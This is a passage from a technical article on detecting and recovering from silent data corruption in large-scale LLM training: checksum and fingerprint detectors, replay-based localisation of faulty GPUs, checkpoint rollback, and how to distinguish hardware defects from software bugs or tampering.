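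AEGIS therefore rechecks a large mismatch before reporting a fault. It saves a small part of the calculation, repeats it later and compares the two results bit for bit. This requires the determinism that ByteDance's training system already provides. If the results are identical, AEGIS attributes the mismatch to rounding. If they differ, it reports the GPU, and engineers can restart from an earlier checkpoint.

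For most multiplications, AEGIS saves only the input row with the largest mismatch and the matching output row, because the model's parameters are still in memory. A row of 4,096 bfloat16 numbers takes 8 kilobytes, while a square matrix of that width takes 34 megabytes. The multiplication that computes the parameter gradients has two temporary inputs, so AEGIS saves a row of one, a column of the other and the matching output.

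AEGIS runs most of its repeat calculations while GPUs would otherwise be idle. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs sometimes has to wait for others. For example, with four groups and 12 portions of data, a simple schedule takes 15 time slots, and each group works in only 12 of them. Any repeat calculations left over run in a short fixed period at the end of each step.

To limit the extra work, it also raises its tolerance after an alarm, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again after a period without alarms. A smaller error soon after an alarm could therefore go unchecked.

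The repeat seems to run on the same GPU, since it uses parameters already in that GPU's memory. A defect that produces exactly the same wrong number twice would then pass as rounding error. This may partly explain why every fault that AEGIS confirmed was intermittent.

### The attention check

Lei and colleagues found a way to test many of the multiplications in attention with one comparison. The attention matrix *P* has a row for each token, containing the weights used to combine the tokens' values *V* into that token's output. Softmax makes each row add up to 1, and the full output is *O* = *PV*.

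In the backward pass, the GPU receives d*O*, the gradient for the output, and computes the gradient for the values:

d*V* = *P*ᵀd*O*

Each row of *P* adds up to 1, so each column of *P*ᵀ does too. Adding up the columns of d*V* therefore gives

**1**ᵀd*V* = (**1**ᵀ*P*ᵀ)d*O* = **1**ᵀd*O*

The column sums of d*V* and d*O* must match because attention divides each token's gradient among tokens in proportions that add up to 1, which keeps the total the same.

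For example, let *P* have the rows (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and let d*O* be 2 for the first token and 4 for the second. Then d*V* is 1 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3 for the first token and 0.75 × 4 = 3 for the second, so d*O* and d*V* each add up to 6. If a fault changes the 0.25 to 0.5, d*V* becomes 4 and 3, which add up to 7.

The check also covers some earlier steps. FlashAttention, the kernel that AEGIS monitors, doesn't store *P*. It recomputes the attention scores in the backward pass and turns them into proportions with a scaling value saved from the forward pass. If an error affects only the scores or only the saved value, the rows of *P* generally stop adding up to 1.

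But if a query or key is wrong before the forward pass uses it, the scores and the scaling value are wrong in the same way, and the rows still add up to 1. The comparison also doesn't test the forward product *PV* or the gradients for queries and keys. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) proposes checking the forward output by comparing its sum with one predicted from the row sums of *V*. The paper builds the check into a chip design, so existing GPUs would need a software version.

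### Comparing results that training computes twice

AEGIS's second method needs no tolerance. To save memory, training systems often discard many activations and recompute them for the backward pass. On a healthy GPU with deterministic settings, the recomputed activations match the originals bit for bit.

When training repeats a calculation, AEGIS combines all the bits of each result into a short XOR fingerprint and compares the two fingerprints. This works for any repeated calculation, including normalization and other operations that have no simple checksum. AEGIS used this method to find the memory fault that ECC had missed.

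AEGIS saves work by taking the fingerprint only at the end of a chain of operations. An error anywhere in the chain usually changes the final result (Lei and colleagues argue that it must), but a small error can disappear when a later operation rounds its output. The intermediate activation would still be wrong, and the backward pass might use it.

Fingerprints can't check the gradient calculations, because training performs those only once. Checksums can check many of them, which matters because errors in the backward pass often do the most damage.

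### What AEGIS found

AEGIS detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, 12 through fingerprints and six through checksums and related warnings. To save time, AEGIS checked only a sample of the multiplications, so these counts don't show that fingerprints are twice as good.

With sampling, the system slowed training by 0.86% on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. Checking every multiplication slowed training by an average of 2.35% in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. If the 0.86% applied throughout, checking used about 300,000 GPU-hours over the deployment, or 17,000 per incident. A 10,000-GPU cluster uses that much in 1.7 hours, so the overhead is easy to justify if a fault would otherwise take days to find.

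Lei and colleagues also ran training ten times on each of eight machines known to be faulty. AEGIS detected all eight, although no single method detected them all. AEGIS had probably identified most of these machines as faulty in the first place, which makes the result less impressive.

Checking jobs again with other methods is a better test of AEGIS. ByteDance periodically replayed whole jobs and examined unexplained crashes and NaNs. It found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred outside the main transformer layers, in computation AEGIS did not check. AEGIS may have missed other faults, since a rare one could escape the replays too.

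AEGIS also issues warnings about mismatches that it has not confirmed. At each step, it compares the mismatch on every replica with the 90th percentile across the replicas, and it issues a warning if one is far larger, for example by a factor of a million. There were 21 such warnings:

| Warnings | What Lei and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 11 | Faulty GPUs whose errors they could reproduce |
| 6 | One suspicious GPU that passed every offline test |
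| 3 | Different GPUs early in training, when normal values change quickly |
| 1 | Not explained in the published breakdown |

At least 52% of the warnings came from faulty GPUs, or 81% if the suspicious GPU was also faulty. That is far better than the 5% in the earlier training monitor example, but several warnings came from the same GPU and the margin was extremely wide.

### Repairing errors during the run

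AEGIS identifies faulty GPUs but leaves the repair to a restart. Two other systems try to undo the damage within the same step.

*ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) targets infinities, NaNs and extremely large numbers in attention. Ordinary checksum correction fails for these because dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN, which doesn't reveal the error's position. ATTNChecker instead searches the row or column for the extreme value and rebuilds it from the others. If the 50 in the earlier example became infinite, subtracting the remaining 43 from the expected row sum of 93 would restore it.

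The system divides attention's six multiplications into three sections and checks each section at its end. By then, a single bad query will have corrupted a whole row of attention scores, but each column contains only one bad score, so the system can use the column sums to repair them all. It can handle one original error per section.

Liang and colleagues injected errors into about a tenth of the positions in each attention matrix while fine-tuning four small models, and their system corrected every error. These tests ran on four GPUs, and the results for 1,024 GPUs are simulated. An infinity usually makes the loss NaN, which engineers would notice without the system, so its main benefit is fewer restarts. In the chip simulation by Tung and colleagues, only 1% of wrong values were infinite or NaN.

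TrainSDC, the scheme by Xia and colleagues, protects against each kind of error differently. Errors in queries and keys are lasting but barely visible, so TrainSDC computes each twice and compares fingerprints of the results. A plain XOR fingerprint misses swapped values, so the scheme adds a second fingerprint that mixes each value with its position.

For the rest of the forward pass, TrainSDC measures how much each monitored block changes the overall size of the activations. It compares each replica's measurement with the median of the others. If one is an outlier, the system discards the gradients and repeats the step.

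The backward pass has no detector. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same number before the optimizer uses them. This makes the gradients larger while the GPU computes them, which changes the effect of a flipped bit. In the earlier example, a gradient of 0.001 had the exponent bits 01110101. After scaling, the bits are 10000100, and flipping the first bit makes the number almost zero instead of multiplying it by 2¹²⁸. The protection is incomplete because flipping the second bit now multiplies the number by 2⁶⁴.

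With ten corrupted values at a time, scaling alone reduced the final loss gap of the Llama 3.2 1B model from 0.0172 to 0.0003. With 100,000 corrupted values, scaling alone still produced infinities, but the full scheme kept the gap at 0.0006.

ATTNChecker left a gap of 0.0175 in the ten-value test, which was no better than using no protection. The comparison favors TrainSDC because its developers chose the faults and spread them across the whole model, while ATTNChecker covers only extreme errors in attention. TrainSDC detected only 41–43% of forward errors when ten values were wrong. It caught every direct error in queries and keys, but 29% of the errors it missed were in attention scores and proportions.

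| System | Response to an error | Evidence | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Lei and colleagues) | Report the GPU so that engineers can restart the run | 18 production incidents | 0.86% with sampling |
| ATTNChecker (Liang and colleagues) | Rebuild the wrong value | Injected errors in four small models | 7% on average |
| TrainSDC (Xia and colleagues) | Repeat the step | Injected errors in models with about 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters | 1.65% and 6.76% |

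AEGIS has by far the strongest evidence for use in a large production run, because it found real defects. The other two systems assume that errors are one-off, and TrainSDC's tests switched the faults off before repeating a step. Correcting a defective GPU's errors one by one would also leave that GPU in the cluster.

### What a checksum cannot show

A matching checksum shows only that the GPU correctly multiplied the matrices it received. If an earlier fault corrupted *A*, or a bug loaded the wrong data, both sides of the comparison use the same wrong input and still match.

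Checksums, like plain XOR fingerprints, are easy to match on purpose. Changing the second row of the example from (43, 50) to (47, 46) keeps its sum at 93. If the software also checks columns, the pattern of four changes described earlier passes both checks. Additional weighted sums make this harder, but someone who knows the weights can still solve for changes that keep every sum the same. TrainSDC's position mixing makes accidental cancellation in fingerprints less likely, but it is not designed to resist an attacker.

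Random weights are a better defense. If the checker chooses them secretly after the product is finished, whoever altered the product can't know which changes will cancel. Changes smaller than the rounding tolerance would still pass.

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, can reveal later changes to a stored checkpoint, but the hashes of *A*, *B* and *AB* alone are not enough to check a multiplication. Someone has to compute the product again, and even a harmless rounding difference will change its hash. Checksums can catch accidental errors in new results with little computation.

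AEGIS could not reliably detect tampering even if it used cryptographic hashes. Suppose an attacker changes the training code to multiply certain activations by 1.01. The code does this in both the forward pass and the recomputation, so the two results match bit for bit. The matrix checksums also agree, because the GPU correctly multiplies the altered numbers. Many software bugs would pass for the same reason, although AEGIS did catch one that made two runs of the same calculation differ.

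Code that controls the calculation can also control the check, for example by raising the tolerance, skipping the comparison or reporting a match that never happened. A clean record from AEGIS is therefore useful evidence about the hardware, but it does almost nothing to rule out software tampering.

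## Replaying suspect steps, finding the machine and restoring the run

When a checksum fails, engineers know which GPU to suspect, but after a loss spike or an unexplained crash, they usually know only roughly when something went wrong. If training is deterministic, they can rerun the steps from around that time and look for a machine whose results differ from those of machines doing the same work.

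ByteDance finds defective GPUs with SDCHunter, a system that Zheng and colleagues designed. SDCHunter first narrows the fault down to one replica, so that training can resume without that replica. It then searches the replica for the defective GPU while the main job continues.

### Running the same data through both halves

SDCHunter loads a recent checkpoint and replays fewer than 100 steps. It splits the replicas in half and gives both halves the same batches, so every replica has a partner doing the same work. In a job with eight replicas, A to H, A might be paired with E, and B with F. Healthy partners should produce the same bits throughout the replay.

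Comparing every intermediate result would take too long, so SDCHunter checks only the numbers that pass from one pipeline stage to the next. If the fingerprints of B and F match after the first stage but differ after the second, the fault is in the second stage of either B or F. SDCHunter can then run a third copy of the work on spare machines to identify which of the two differs from it. This works as long as the copies are not all wrong in the same way.

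The earliest mismatch is the one that helps locate the fault, because the all-reduce at the end of the step spreads the bad gradient to every replica in the same half. After that, all their fingerprints differ from their partners'.

The replay uses the production model, data, kernels and message order. Zheng and colleagues decided against a smaller test model because many defective GPUs fail only on particular operations and values. But splitting the job means that each half adds up gradients from fewer replicas, so the replay will probably not match the original run bit for bit, and the two halves can be compared only with each other.

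Once SDCHunter has found the suspect replica, engineers remove its machines and restart the job from the last verified checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues report that training resumes within an hour. At 20 seconds per step, 100 steps take 33 minutes, which leaves the rest of the hour for loading the checkpoint and restarting.

### Finding the GPU

SDCHunter next replays the problem step on the suspect replica and on a healthy one, this time recording a fingerprint of every intermediate tensor (array of numbers). It compares the fingerprints layer by layer until it finds the first difference. Later tensors may differ too, but only because they depend on the wrong one. The training software records which GPU computed each tensor, so SDCHunter can trace the first wrong tensor to a specific GPU and kernel.

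Engineers then confirm the defect offline, starting with the vendor's diagnostic tools. If the GPU passes, they replay the recorded work many times, gradually shortening it until they have a single kernel that repeatedly gives wrong results. Zheng and colleagues report that this also takes less than an hour.

The speed of a replay depends heavily on how much is checked. In the table, coverage is presumably the share of intermediate results that the fingerprints test directly. The last column applies the measured overheads to steps that normally take 20 seconds.

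| Fingerprints | Added time | Coverage | Time for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 33 minutes |
| At communication boundaries | 4.3% | 5.65% | 35 minutes |
| After every layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | 46 minutes |
| After every kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% | 4 hours 21 minutes |

Checking every kernel across a whole cluster would occupy thousands of GPUs for hours. It can also hide the fault, since heavy recording made errors less frequent on two of the defective GPUs. If a heavily monitored replay finds nothing, engineers should repeat it with lighter checks before they declare the machine healthy.

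### How well SDCHunter works

SDCHunter slowed training by 1.1% to 3.9% in tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, with models of 50 and 150 billion parameters. By the time of the study, it had found 40 defective GPUs in production, and the time needed for offline debugging had fallen from several days to under an hour.

The reported 100% real-world coverage means little because Zheng and colleagues measured it against GPUs already confirmed as defective. Fault injection is a better test because the researchers knew every fault in advance. SDCHunter detected 91% of injected faults, on average three steps after they occurred. It also identified the faulty GPU in every case it was scored on, while the vendor's tools did so in only 60% of real cases.

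Even the 91% may be too high for rare faults. It seems to measure how often SDCHunter detects an error that occurs during its checks, but a real defect may not produce an error during the replay.

SDCHunter also runs only after a trigger, such as a loss spike or a crash. Most of the incidents AEGIS detected would probably never have prompted a replay. The company uses SDCHunter alongside online detection and the comparison tool by Zhou and colleagues, which can also trace software bugs.

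### Why a clean replay proves little

If a defective GPU makes an error in a fraction *p* of replays, *n* replays in a row will all be clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that probability has to fall to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

At an error rate of 1%, this gives 299 replays. The table shows how quickly the number grows and includes Zheng and colleagues' estimates of the consequences for a full training run. Their rates refer to errors visible in the loss curve. The debugging figures are shares of the computation needed to train the whole model, assuming engineers use ByteDance's earlier replay method.

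| Error rate | Replays for 95% confidence | Time at 20 seconds each | Corrupted checkpoints | Debugging cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 minutes | At most 1 | 0.29% |
| 1% | 299 | 1.7 hours | About 1 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17 hours | 1 or more | 29% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 6.9 days | 10 or more | 290% |

At the lowest rate, finding one bad GPU would take almost three times as much computation as training the model. Adding machines to the replay doesn't help much, because the errors come from one particular GPU, which has to run every replay.

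A short clean replay barely changes the odds that a GPU is defective if the defect rarely causes errors. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a GPU is defective. If the defect would cause an error in 1% of replays, 100 clean replays lower that chance to 27%. If it would cause an error in 0.01% of replays, the same 100 replays lower the chance only to 49.8%.

A frequent fault can disappear for a while. In the ByteDance case, the loss spiked in the first two runs from a checkpoint but not in the next two. The spikes later came back, and six of the ten runs had one. At that rate, two runs would both be clean 16% of the time. The later spikes also occurred at different steps, which a repeatable software bug would not normally cause.

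This arithmetic implies that replaying 100 steps would rarely expose some of the faulty GPUs that SDCHunter found. Zheng and colleagues report that these GPUs had error rates as low as 0.000001% of replays. If one replay is one training step, 100 steps would reveal such a fault about once in a million attempts. If the rate instead applies to single operations and the GPU performs 2,000 of them per step, the chance is still only 0.2%. Either these GPUs failed much more often in the original job than in later tests, or engineers found them in some other way, perhaps through longer offline tests. Of the 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied in detail, 10 came from offline tests with production workloads.

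Shortening the recorded work makes large numbers of replays practical. If engineers can reduce a 20-second step to a 10-millisecond calculation, 30,000 replays take five minutes. But the shorter calculation may put less load on the chip and fail to trigger the fault. The replay counts also assume a constant error rate, while real rates vary with temperature and voltage, so the counts are best treated as minimums.

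### Comparing a replay with the original step

If the system saved fingerprints of the original calculation, it can detect a fault that doesn't recur. A single replay will almost certainly give the right result, and the mismatch with the original fingerprints exposes the error. A rare fault is then easier to catch than one that makes the same mistake every time. Saving fingerprints during normal training is therefore far more useful than starting after an alarm.

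Google's system for its TPUs repeats a suspicious step immediately. According to *Gemini 2.5*, it then compares checksums of each chip's intermediate results to find the source of the corruption. Google gives few details, so the system could be comparing them with checksums from the original step, from other chips, or both. On earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many possibly corrupt steps. The new system identified chips with intermittent faults within a few minutes.

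False alarms caused most of Google's repeats, but the system repeated only 0.25% of steps. Replays and rollbacks for debugging the model itself made up about 4.5% of computed steps.

NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine*, part of the Megatron training library, also checks a suspicious result by rerunning the step. The training code might flag a loss that is NaN, or one more than ten times the largest value in a recent sample. The same GPU then repeats the forward and backward passes. If the result changes, the software reports a transient error. If it stays the same, the job saves a checkpoint and restarts so that a different GPU can repeat the step. If the second GPU produces a different result, the software reports a persistent error. Otherwise, it reports that the original result was correct for that input.

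These labels can mislead an investigator. A GPU that makes an error 1% of the time will almost always give a different answer on the rerun, so the software will report a transient error even though the chip has a permanent defect. All the faults that Lei and colleagues confirmed at ByteDance were permanent but intermittent in this way. Engineers should therefore investigate a GPU with a "transient" verdict rather than keep using it.

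The "correct" verdict can also be misleading, because the feature can repeat only the current step. If an earlier error has damaged the parameters, every healthy GPU will compute the same bad loss from them, and the software will report a correct result. NVIDIA acknowledges this limitation and plans to extend the feature. It is off by default, and the documentation of a related NVIDIA library still labels it experimental.

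The feature doesn't require bitwise determinism. Engineers can set a tolerance for the comparison, as long as the program makes the same sequence of checks each time. The comparison will miss errors within the tolerance, but those are less likely to have raised the alarm.

### Locating a machine with two groupings

ByteDance's earlier system, ByteRobust, finds a faulty machine by running two replays, with the cluster divided into different groups each time. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first replay uses six groups of four neighbors, such as 12 to 15. The second groups every sixth machine, such as 1, 7, 13 and 19. If those two groups fail, machine 13 must be faulty because it is the only one in both.

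Two rounds are enough for a cluster of any size, provided that no group has more machines than there are groups. But the fault has to appear in both rounds, so if each replay has a 50% chance of triggering it, the method succeeds only 25% of the time. The method also relies on there being only one faulty machine. If machine 20 were defective as well, machine 14 would also appear faulty, even though it is healthy. Wan and colleagues report that each incident typically involves only one faulty machine.

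ByteRobust keeps the tensor and pipeline layout of the real job but removes some of the model's layers to save time. SDCHunter keeps the full model, so it is more likely to trigger faults that depend on particular values.

ByteRobust tries simpler remedies before it starts these replays. Across 19 large jobs, removing machines flagged by monitoring resolved 32.52% of failures, restarting the job resolved 22.70%, and reverting to older code resolved 9.20%. Only 1.23% needed the two-way replay.

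This order makes sense for getting a job running again, but it can leave a bad GPU in place. When all its tests pass, ByteRobust treats the failure as temporary and restarts the job on the same machines. A GPU with an intermittent fault could easily pass the tests and behave normally after the restart, so some of the failures that a restart "resolved" may have been silent corruption. Engineers should record which machines were in use during each of these incidents and check whether the same ones keep appearing.

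### Choosing a checkpoint

The latest checkpoint is often the wrong place to restart, because a run can save several damaged checkpoints before the fault affects the loss. Zheng and colleagues tracked intermediate results on defective GPUs and found wrong values well before the loss changed.

A loss that has returned to normal doesn't show that a checkpoint is undamaged either, because the query and key errors that Xia and colleagues injected did lasting damage while barely changing the loss.

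In a deterministic run, engineers can find the first damaged checkpoint by replaying from an older one on trusted machines. Suppose the alarm came at step 10,400 and the run saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. The engineers replay from step 9,500 and compare hashes at each later checkpoint. If the hashes match at steps 9,750 and 10,000 but differ at 10,250, the error entered between steps 10,000 and 10,250. At 20 seconds per step, reaching step 10,250 takes a little over four hours. The replay also produces a repaired version of that checkpoint, so training can continue from there.

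Matching hashes show only that nothing went wrong between the two checkpoints. If the checkpoint at step 9,500 was already damaged, the replay will carry the damage forward. The starting checkpoint therefore needs separate evidence that it is sound, such as an earlier matching replay or a date before the suspect GPU joined the run.

The replay must also use the original number of replicas, because changing it alters the order of additions. Engineers who want to compare hashes should therefore replace a suspect machine with a spare. Google's system can instead continue with fewer chips after a failure. This delays training by tens of seconds, rather than the ten minutes or more needed to bring in healthy machines, but a later replay would have to reproduce each change in the number of chips.

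Wan and colleagues estimate how many machines might fail together and keep enough spares ready to replace them quickly in 99% of cases, which comes to four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. The spares run self-tests before joining, but such tests miss many defective GPUs. Repeating a few steps whose results are known after the restart is a better check. ByteDance sometimes does this after code changes, going back several steps to confirm that the new loss matches the old one bit for bit.

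ByteRobust can save a checkpoint of the model's state after every step with less than 0.9% overhead, which makes recovery from a crash much faster. Frequent checkpoints don't solve silent damage, though, because if engineers notice an error 100 steps late, the newest checkpoints all contain it. They also need some older checkpoints, stored for longer than the fault is likely to stay hidden.

Without determinism, hashes don't help, and engineers have to rely on records of where and when each GPU worked. The safest restart point is the last checkpoint before the defective GPU joined the run. If the GPU was there from the beginning, the team would have to start over, which few teams would accept for a model that otherwise looks healthy. They can instead retrain a short stretch several times on healthy machines to measure normal variation, then check whether the suspect run falls outside it.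 Xia and colleagues used this method on their two small models. A difference larger than the normal variation is good evidence of damage, but a smaller one doesn't rule out damage.

Rolling back isn't always worth the lost work. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, the average fault set training back by only 30 to 40 steps, so repeating 250 steps to undo one would lose more progress than it recovered. But that average comes from small models, and a few faults do far more damage than the rest. A rollback is easier to justify if the fault recurred many times, if the model's abilities have changed, or if the developer needs to show exactly how the model was trained.

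### When repeating one step is enough

Repeating a single step fully repairs an error if engineers catch it before the optimizer changes the parameters, because until then the error exists only in activations and gradients, which the system can discard. NVIDIA's rerun feature repeats the forward and backward passes before the optimizer runs, so it mainly has to restore the random-number state and return to the start of the batch.

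MindSpore, Huawei's AI framework, has a similar recovery function for abnormal losses and gradient norms. Repeating flagged steps was also enough in the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues. Their detector reads the gradients and optimizer statistics, so in a distributed run each machine could check its own before the all-reduce. That would stop a bad gradient from spreading and identify the machine it came from.

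The repeated step needs a correct starting state and hardware that doesn't produce the same error. If an error reached the parameters several steps ago, repeating only the current step will preserve the damage, so engineers have to go back to a state from before the error. They should also repeat at least the suspicious part on a different GPU, in case the first one produces the same error every time.

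Repeating a step successfully corrects its result, but the GPU that made the error is still in the cluster and will probably make more.

### When to trust a GPU again

Passing a standard test does not show that a suspect GPU is safe to return to a large run. After a reboot, the GPU at ByteDance passed every offline test, but it corrupted training again a month later.

That case suggests removing a suspect machine and replaying the recorded work on it before rebooting. Engineers should keep the recording even after they replace the GPU, because they may have no other way to show the vendor that the device is defective and can also use it to test the repaired machine.

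The rarer the fault, the more clean replays are needed. If a GPU made one error in 10,000 steps, it takes about 30,000 clean replays to make it unlikely that the GPU has a fault of that frequency. A fixed test of an hour or a night may be far too short. Zheng and colleagues likewise conclude that a fixed-length stress test is not a reliable basis for accepting a GPU.

Leaving a suspect GPU idle usually wastes less computing time than risking another error. Idling one GPU for a 54-day run wastes 1,296 GPU-hours. If its next error would force a cluster of 10,000 GPUs to repeat one hour of training, that would waste 10,000 GPU-hours, so returning the GPU makes sense only if the chance of such an error is below about 13%. Returning a GPU with a confirmed defect is much riskier, since the faults at ByteDance kept recurring and error rates usually rose with time.

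If engineers remove the whole server, its eight idle GPUs waste about 10,400 GPU-hours over the same period, slightly more than the repeated hour. Replacing the faulty GPU quickly is then better than leaving seven healthy ones unused.

Many of the machines engineers remove are healthy. When a job hangs or slows down, ByteRobust may remove a whole group of eight machines even though only one or two are faulty, and SDCHunter removes all the machines of a suspect replica. If a later search traces the first wrong tensor to one GPU, the other machines can return to service, because that GPU accounts for the incident. If the search finds nothing, all the machines remain suspect, but engineers can still use them in jobs that repeat or check most of their calculations.

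## Deciding between a hardware fault, a bug, instability and tampering

A replay can identify the first wrong tensor and the GPU that computed it, but not always why it is wrong. A defective chip, a software bug and altered code can all produce the same wrong number. To tell them apart, investigators change one part of the setup at a time and see whether the error goes away. If the error moves with a GPU to another server, the hardware is probably at fault. If it occurs only with one code version, the likely cause is a bug, and if it occurs only with one batch of data, the cause is the data or the code that processes it. An error that appears only where one person or account had access may be tampering.

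### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows what to expect from each cause in a deterministic run. The last column covers altered software, the most likely way to tamper with a run. A disk image is the saved copy of the operating system and programs that a server starts from.

| Test | Defective GPU | Software bug | Numerical instability | Altered software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the step unchanged | Error may come and go | Same error, unless the bug depends on timing | Same spike | Same error, unless the code varies it |
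| Same step on another GPU | Error disappears | Error remains | Spike remains | Error remains if the altered files are there too |
| Same GPU with other work | Error may return | Error disappears if the work doesn't use the faulty code | Spike disappears | Error disappears if that work isn't a target |
| Same data on another software build | Error usually remains | Error disappears if the build lacks the bug | Spike usually remains | Error disappears if the build is clean |
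| Same code with other data | Error may disappear | Error may disappear | Spike often comes later | Error disappears unless the data trigger it |
| Same job under another account or disk image | Error remains | Error remains unless the settings differ | Spike remains | Error disappears if only that account or image has the change |

Each test works only if nothing else changes. Moving a step to another GPU usually moves it to another server too, with its own drivers, settings and copies of the libraries. In the disputed ByteDance intern case, engineers reportedly found altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch. An error from such a change would appear only on that machine, just like an error from a bad GPU. To separate the two, engineers can swap GPUs between servers or restart the suspect server from a trusted disk image. If the error stays with the server after a swap, the cause is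 its software or another part, such as its CPU. Zheng and colleagues occasionally traced silent data corruption to CPUs.

If the error is intermittent, the new GPU needs several clean runs. Engineers should then move the work back to the suspect GPU, because if the error returns, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Replaying a job on fewer machines can accidentally leave out the cause of the failure. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure in a job on 1,024 machines that did not recur in a replay on 512, which did not include the faulty machine.

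To test another software build, a team needs an earlier one that gave correct results. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes a routine way to keep such a baseline. The Argonne team uses its own modified copy of torchtitan, a PyTorch training library, and merged outside changes into it 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, the team runs 50 deterministic steps and checks that the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use match the baseline exactly. If they don't, it searches for the change responsible. Even if a problem went unnoticed until after the last merge, a binary search would find the faulty merge in at most six tests. But a 50-step test can't reveal code that stays inactive until later in a run, and a saboteur could easily write such code.

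### Hardware faults that looked like bugs

Engineers can reach the right diagnosis from incomplete evidence. ByteDance engineers ran training ten times from one checkpoint, and six of the runs had loss spikes at different steps, which pointed to hardware. According to Zheng and colleagues, the engineers then stopped training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

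That confirmation was necessary because some bugs also appear at different steps in different runs. Zhou and colleagues report that the race condition ByteDance's experts had failed to find in five days appeared at step 3,081 in one run and around step 1,535 in a later one. A change in the failing step between runs rules out most repeatable bugs, but not those that depend on timing.

Crashes can be even more misleading, because the error message may point to a correct line of code. This happened in the ByteDance crash that began with a corrupted token count.

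In another crash, a program had just divided each token's ID by the vocabulary size and kept the remainder. With a vocabulary of 160,000, the remainder must be between 0 and 159,999. The defective GPU returned a wrong value, which sent a later lookup outside its table. If a log of the operation shows a valid input and an impossible remainder, the only likely causes are a hardware fault or a stray write to the same memory. Engineers who find such a value can test the hardware before ruling out every software explanation.

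Finding the cause can take weeks. In one case that Zhou and colleagues describe, a wrong bit sent a token to the wrong group of experts. This caused a shape error about 30 operations later, in the backward pass, and engineers needed 14 days to trace it. Of the 11 cases for which Zhou and colleagues have reliable times, this was the only hardware fault and took the longest. The other ten took between four hours and eight days. Their comparison tool reduced the 14 days to about 30 minutes, most of which engineers spent confirming that the hardware was at fault.

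### Bugs that looked like hardware faults

Five of the other ten cases were timing errors in software, such as a missing instruction to wait for earlier work. These bugs are the hardest to distinguish from a defective GPU because they are intermittent, may appear only with particular data, and can corrupt just a few numbers. Recording a lot of data during a run can hide both kinds of fault, and it made four of the 20 bugs Zhou and colleagues studied impossible to reproduce.

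The race condition at step 3,081 was in a standard PyTorch kernel that computes gradients for the model's token table. It had been there for seven years and caused errors only with rare combinations of tokens. Engineers had been investigating the forward pass, where the symptom appeared, but the error had occurred in the previous backward pass.

A bug can also trigger a detector designed for hardware faults. In one case, a kernel wrote outside its allocated memory and triggered AEGIS, the detector that Lei and colleagues built. Running the same input on a different GPU helps distinguish a bug from a hardware fault, because a bug should cause problems there too.

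OpenAI had a similar problem while training GPT-4.5, which its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, discussed in a public conversation about the project. According to Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, the training code mostly used specialized kernels but switched to ordinary PyTorch operations in rare cases. One of those operations, torch.sum, had a bug. The function accessed the wrong memory, but only with certain data and on certain code paths, according to a summary of the conversation published by the company TIMEWELL. The team first suspected the more complex kernels and considered torch.sum the least likely cause. The bug explained several symptoms that had seemed unrelated.

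The bug apparently caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, a rate Tootoonchian said was easy to dismiss. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, it also caused silent errors and took extensive debugging to isolate. From the loss curve alone, a rare error that depends on the data could equally come from a bug or a defective chip. But a bug in shared code should affect many GPUs at a similar rate, while a hardware defect should affect only the chip that has it.

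### What known silent bugs have in common

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from bug reports on GitHub. Users' code and training frameworks each caused 32% of them. Mathematical operations accounted for 12%, hardware and drivers for 12%, compilers for 8% and other causes for 4%.

These shares are a poor guide to how often hardware causes the errors in a large run. The researchers chose well-documented errors that they could probably reproduce, and intermittent hardware faults are hard to reproduce. Most people who report bugs on GitHub also use far fewer GPUs than a large AI company does.

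The bugs are often simple. One program didn't clear the old gradients between steps. Another enlarged images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 224 by 224. That gave the model about 21 times as many pixels to process, so the main symptom was slow training.

A software bug in the training of BLOOM left GPUs with different values for parameters that should have been identical, which might suggest bad hardware. BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters that Hugging Face and its partners trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. Tensor parallelism split most of the layers across GPUs, but each GPU kept a full copy of the small normalization layers. The optimizer clipped the gradients for these layers on only the first GPU, so the copies slowly drifted apart.

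The loss looked normal, and the bug went unnoticed for ten days. The team needed nine more days to merge the different copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

The differences appeared only in layers that the software hadn't split, and they were always between the first GPU in a group and the others. A defective chip would be unlikely to affect only those layers or to produce the same pattern in every group, so this pattern would have helped with the diagnosis.

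Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that finds such patterns automatically. It runs well-tested example programs, records what they do and works out rules that hold in them, such as "these copies stay identical". It also works out when each rule applies, since the rule about copies holds only for layers that the software doesn't split. It then checks the rules during a real training job.

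TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step. University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025) reports that existing methods detected only two. The tool also found six unknown bugs in popular training libraries. But a violation of one of TrainCheck's rules doesn't always identify the type of cause. A defective GPU could also make copies of the model differ, so engineers would still have to test whether the error recurs when the same code runs on a different GPU.

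### Does a mismatch prove a hardware fault?

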